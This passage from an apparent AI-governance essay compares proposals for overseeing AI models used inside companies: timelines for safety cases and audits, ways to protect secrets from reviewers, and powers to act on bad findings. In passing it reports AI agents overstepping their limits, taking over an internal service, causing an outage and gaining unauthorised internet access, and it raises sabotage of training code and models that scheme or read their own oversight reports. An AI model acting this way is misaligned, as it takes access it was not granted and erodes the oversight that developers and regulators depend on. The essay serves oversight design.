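| *AI Behind Closed Doors* | Tests, board decision and system card all complete by day 0 | New tests and a new decision before day 40, if the upgrade counts as a new system | Board oversight continues in both cases |
| Delaney and colleagues | Full safety case to the regulator by day 14 | Updated safety case by day 54 | If kept in-house, next quarterly report around day 145; if released, the model may drop out of scope |
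| Charnock and colleagues | Report on the new model, with no set number of days | Another report, then the next by about day 130 | Reports continue in both cases while the model does privileged tasks |
| Brundage and colleagues, Level 1 | No audit of this model required | No audit of this model required | If released, probably an audit at around this time; if not, possibly none |
| Brundage and colleagues, Level 2 | Covered only if the auditors sample this model | The company warns the auditors; they review any certification the change affects | The audit continues in both cases |

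On day 10, the board members and, in most versions of the plan, a government agency would know about the model under the first scheme. A regulator relying on Delaney and colleagues' standard might have to wait four more days, but would then get a full argument about the model's risks. Under Charnock and colleagues' disclosure scheme, the public might already have read a general description of what the model can do and how the company monitors it. They might also still be waiting, because the scheme sets no deadline for disclosure after a change. A Level 1 auditor would probably not have heard of the model, while a Level 3 auditor would have watched the company decide to use it.

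If the company decides that the upgrade doesn't undermine the existing safety case, the next report under Delaney and colleagues' standard isn't due until day 105, about three months after the first. The model could then have been changing training code for 65 days before the regulator heard of it. Charnock and colleagues anticipate this problem and require a report on any new privileged use, even when the company thinks its safety case already covers the risk. An assessor can more easily check whether a model has a new task than whether its risk has grown.

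The proposals also differ in how they treat a model after release. Delaney and colleagues cover systems that are riskier than anything the developer has released, so staff use of a model may fall outside their standard once customers have the same model. A version with weaker safeguards or wider access would still count. Charnock and colleagues keep asking about a model for as long as it does privileged tasks. Their rule is better for sabotage, because giving customers access to a model doesn't make it safer for that model to edit training code.

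OpenAI's research prototype is a harder test of Delaney and colleagues' standard, which also calls for a new safety case within 14 days of a significant and unforeseen security incident. OpenAI's agents caused an outage and took over an internal service between 4 and 6 July 2026. Counting from 6 July, the safety case would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. If OpenAI had treated the unauthorised internet access in late May as significant, the deadline would have fallen in mid-June, which might have helped. Periodic reports are too slow for emergencies, which Delaney and colleagues leave to separate incident reporting.

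The prototype also misbehaved during training. The two reporting schemes and the scheme in *AI Behind Closed Doors* all start with internal use, so none of them clearly covers the training run. Brundage and colleagues, however, list training runs among the events that can call for a review.

### Which safeguard protects which secret

Companies can reduce the risk of leaks in several ways, but each method protects a different kind of information.

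On-premises work protects material that reviewers could otherwise copy, such as model weights, source code and raw transcripts. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that outside experts might fly in to test a model in a secure environment from which they can take nothing away. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors use company devices that record what they do. Neither method stops people from remembering what they read, so on-premises work protects training methods and release plans much less.

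Vetting is meant to keep out spies, so it mainly protects security secrets. To protect commercial secrets, Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea of a "clean team" from company mergers, where a few people see both companies' confidential figures but take no part in decisions that those figures could improperly influence. An assessor who has read one developer's training plans could similarly avoid working for its rivals. A company can also divide the material among several auditors so that none sees all of it, but someone then has to combine their findings without missing problems that span more than one auditor's share.

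Delaney and colleagues put everything about malicious insiders in a confidential annex, because a description of who has access and how the company watches them would help anyone planning a theft. They also advise companies to consider, when redacting the public summary, that a misbehaving model might read it. Confidential annexes put information about several developers' weaknesses in one government office, which then needs good security too. Companies can also use them to hide embarrassing facts that have nothing to do with security, and only an expert regulator would notice.

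Delayed publication works for secrets that soon lose their value. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company tell auditors and regulators immediately which family an internal model belongs to, and tell the public after a short delay. The same approach would suit release dates, the existence of a training run and the date staff first used a model. It wouldn't suit a method for attacking widely used cryptography, which can stay dangerous for years. If a figure remains sensitive, the company can publish less detailed information, such as a trend in computing power without the number of chips.

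Assessors also need to keep their private test questions secret, because a company that learns them can train its model to pass. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, could let an assessor test a model without either side seeing the other's material. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in real use. For now, assessors testing a leading model mostly have to rely on the company's promise not to keep the questions or train on them.

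### When the finding is bad

Delaney and colleagues ask a company to argue that its model is safe enough to use, but they give nobody the power to reject the argument. They concede that reports are no substitute for technical safeguards and are of little use if regulators can't assess them. Charnock and colleagues expect companies to be fairly truthful even without outside checks, because a written record can be used against them later. That is a reasonable defence against deliberate lies, but it helps little when a company sincerely believes a bad argument. Reports can still lead to action if a regulator has other powers, such as California's power to subpoena documents, though regulators usually use such powers after harm has occurred.

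Auditors have more influence, at least in theory. If a company refuses access without a good reason, it should expect auditors to assume the worst, as financial auditors may when a client withholds records. Brundage and colleagues would also let a certification lapse when the facts behind it change. They expect customers, insurers and investors to apply pressure, and recommend that governments make audits a condition of buying AI systems.

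Pressure from customers would fail if auditors certified models one at a time, because an internal-only model has no customers. It can work if auditors certify the whole company, since a serious fault in an unreleased model could then reduce sales of the company's other products, and this is a further reason to audit companies instead of products. But a company whose products sell well without a certificate could ignore the finding and keep using the model.

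Only *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes letting anyone stop internal use directly. The board it describes could refuse permission, and in high-stakes cases a government agency could "vet and veto" certain decisions. But the recommendations are for companies, and a company can withdraw a power it granted voluntarily. An agency would also need enough time and expertise to use a veto well. In 24 hours it could do little more than read the company's results. Even Anthropic's staff, who knew Mythos best, missed the worst of its behaviour in their 24-hour check.

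A narrower power would be easier to use. A regulator could order a company to suspend a model's riskiest permissions, such as changing training code, when a safety case is overdue or the company refuses an auditor access without good reason. The regulator could establish either without judging whether the model is scheming, and staff could keep using the model for other work while the company fixed the problem.
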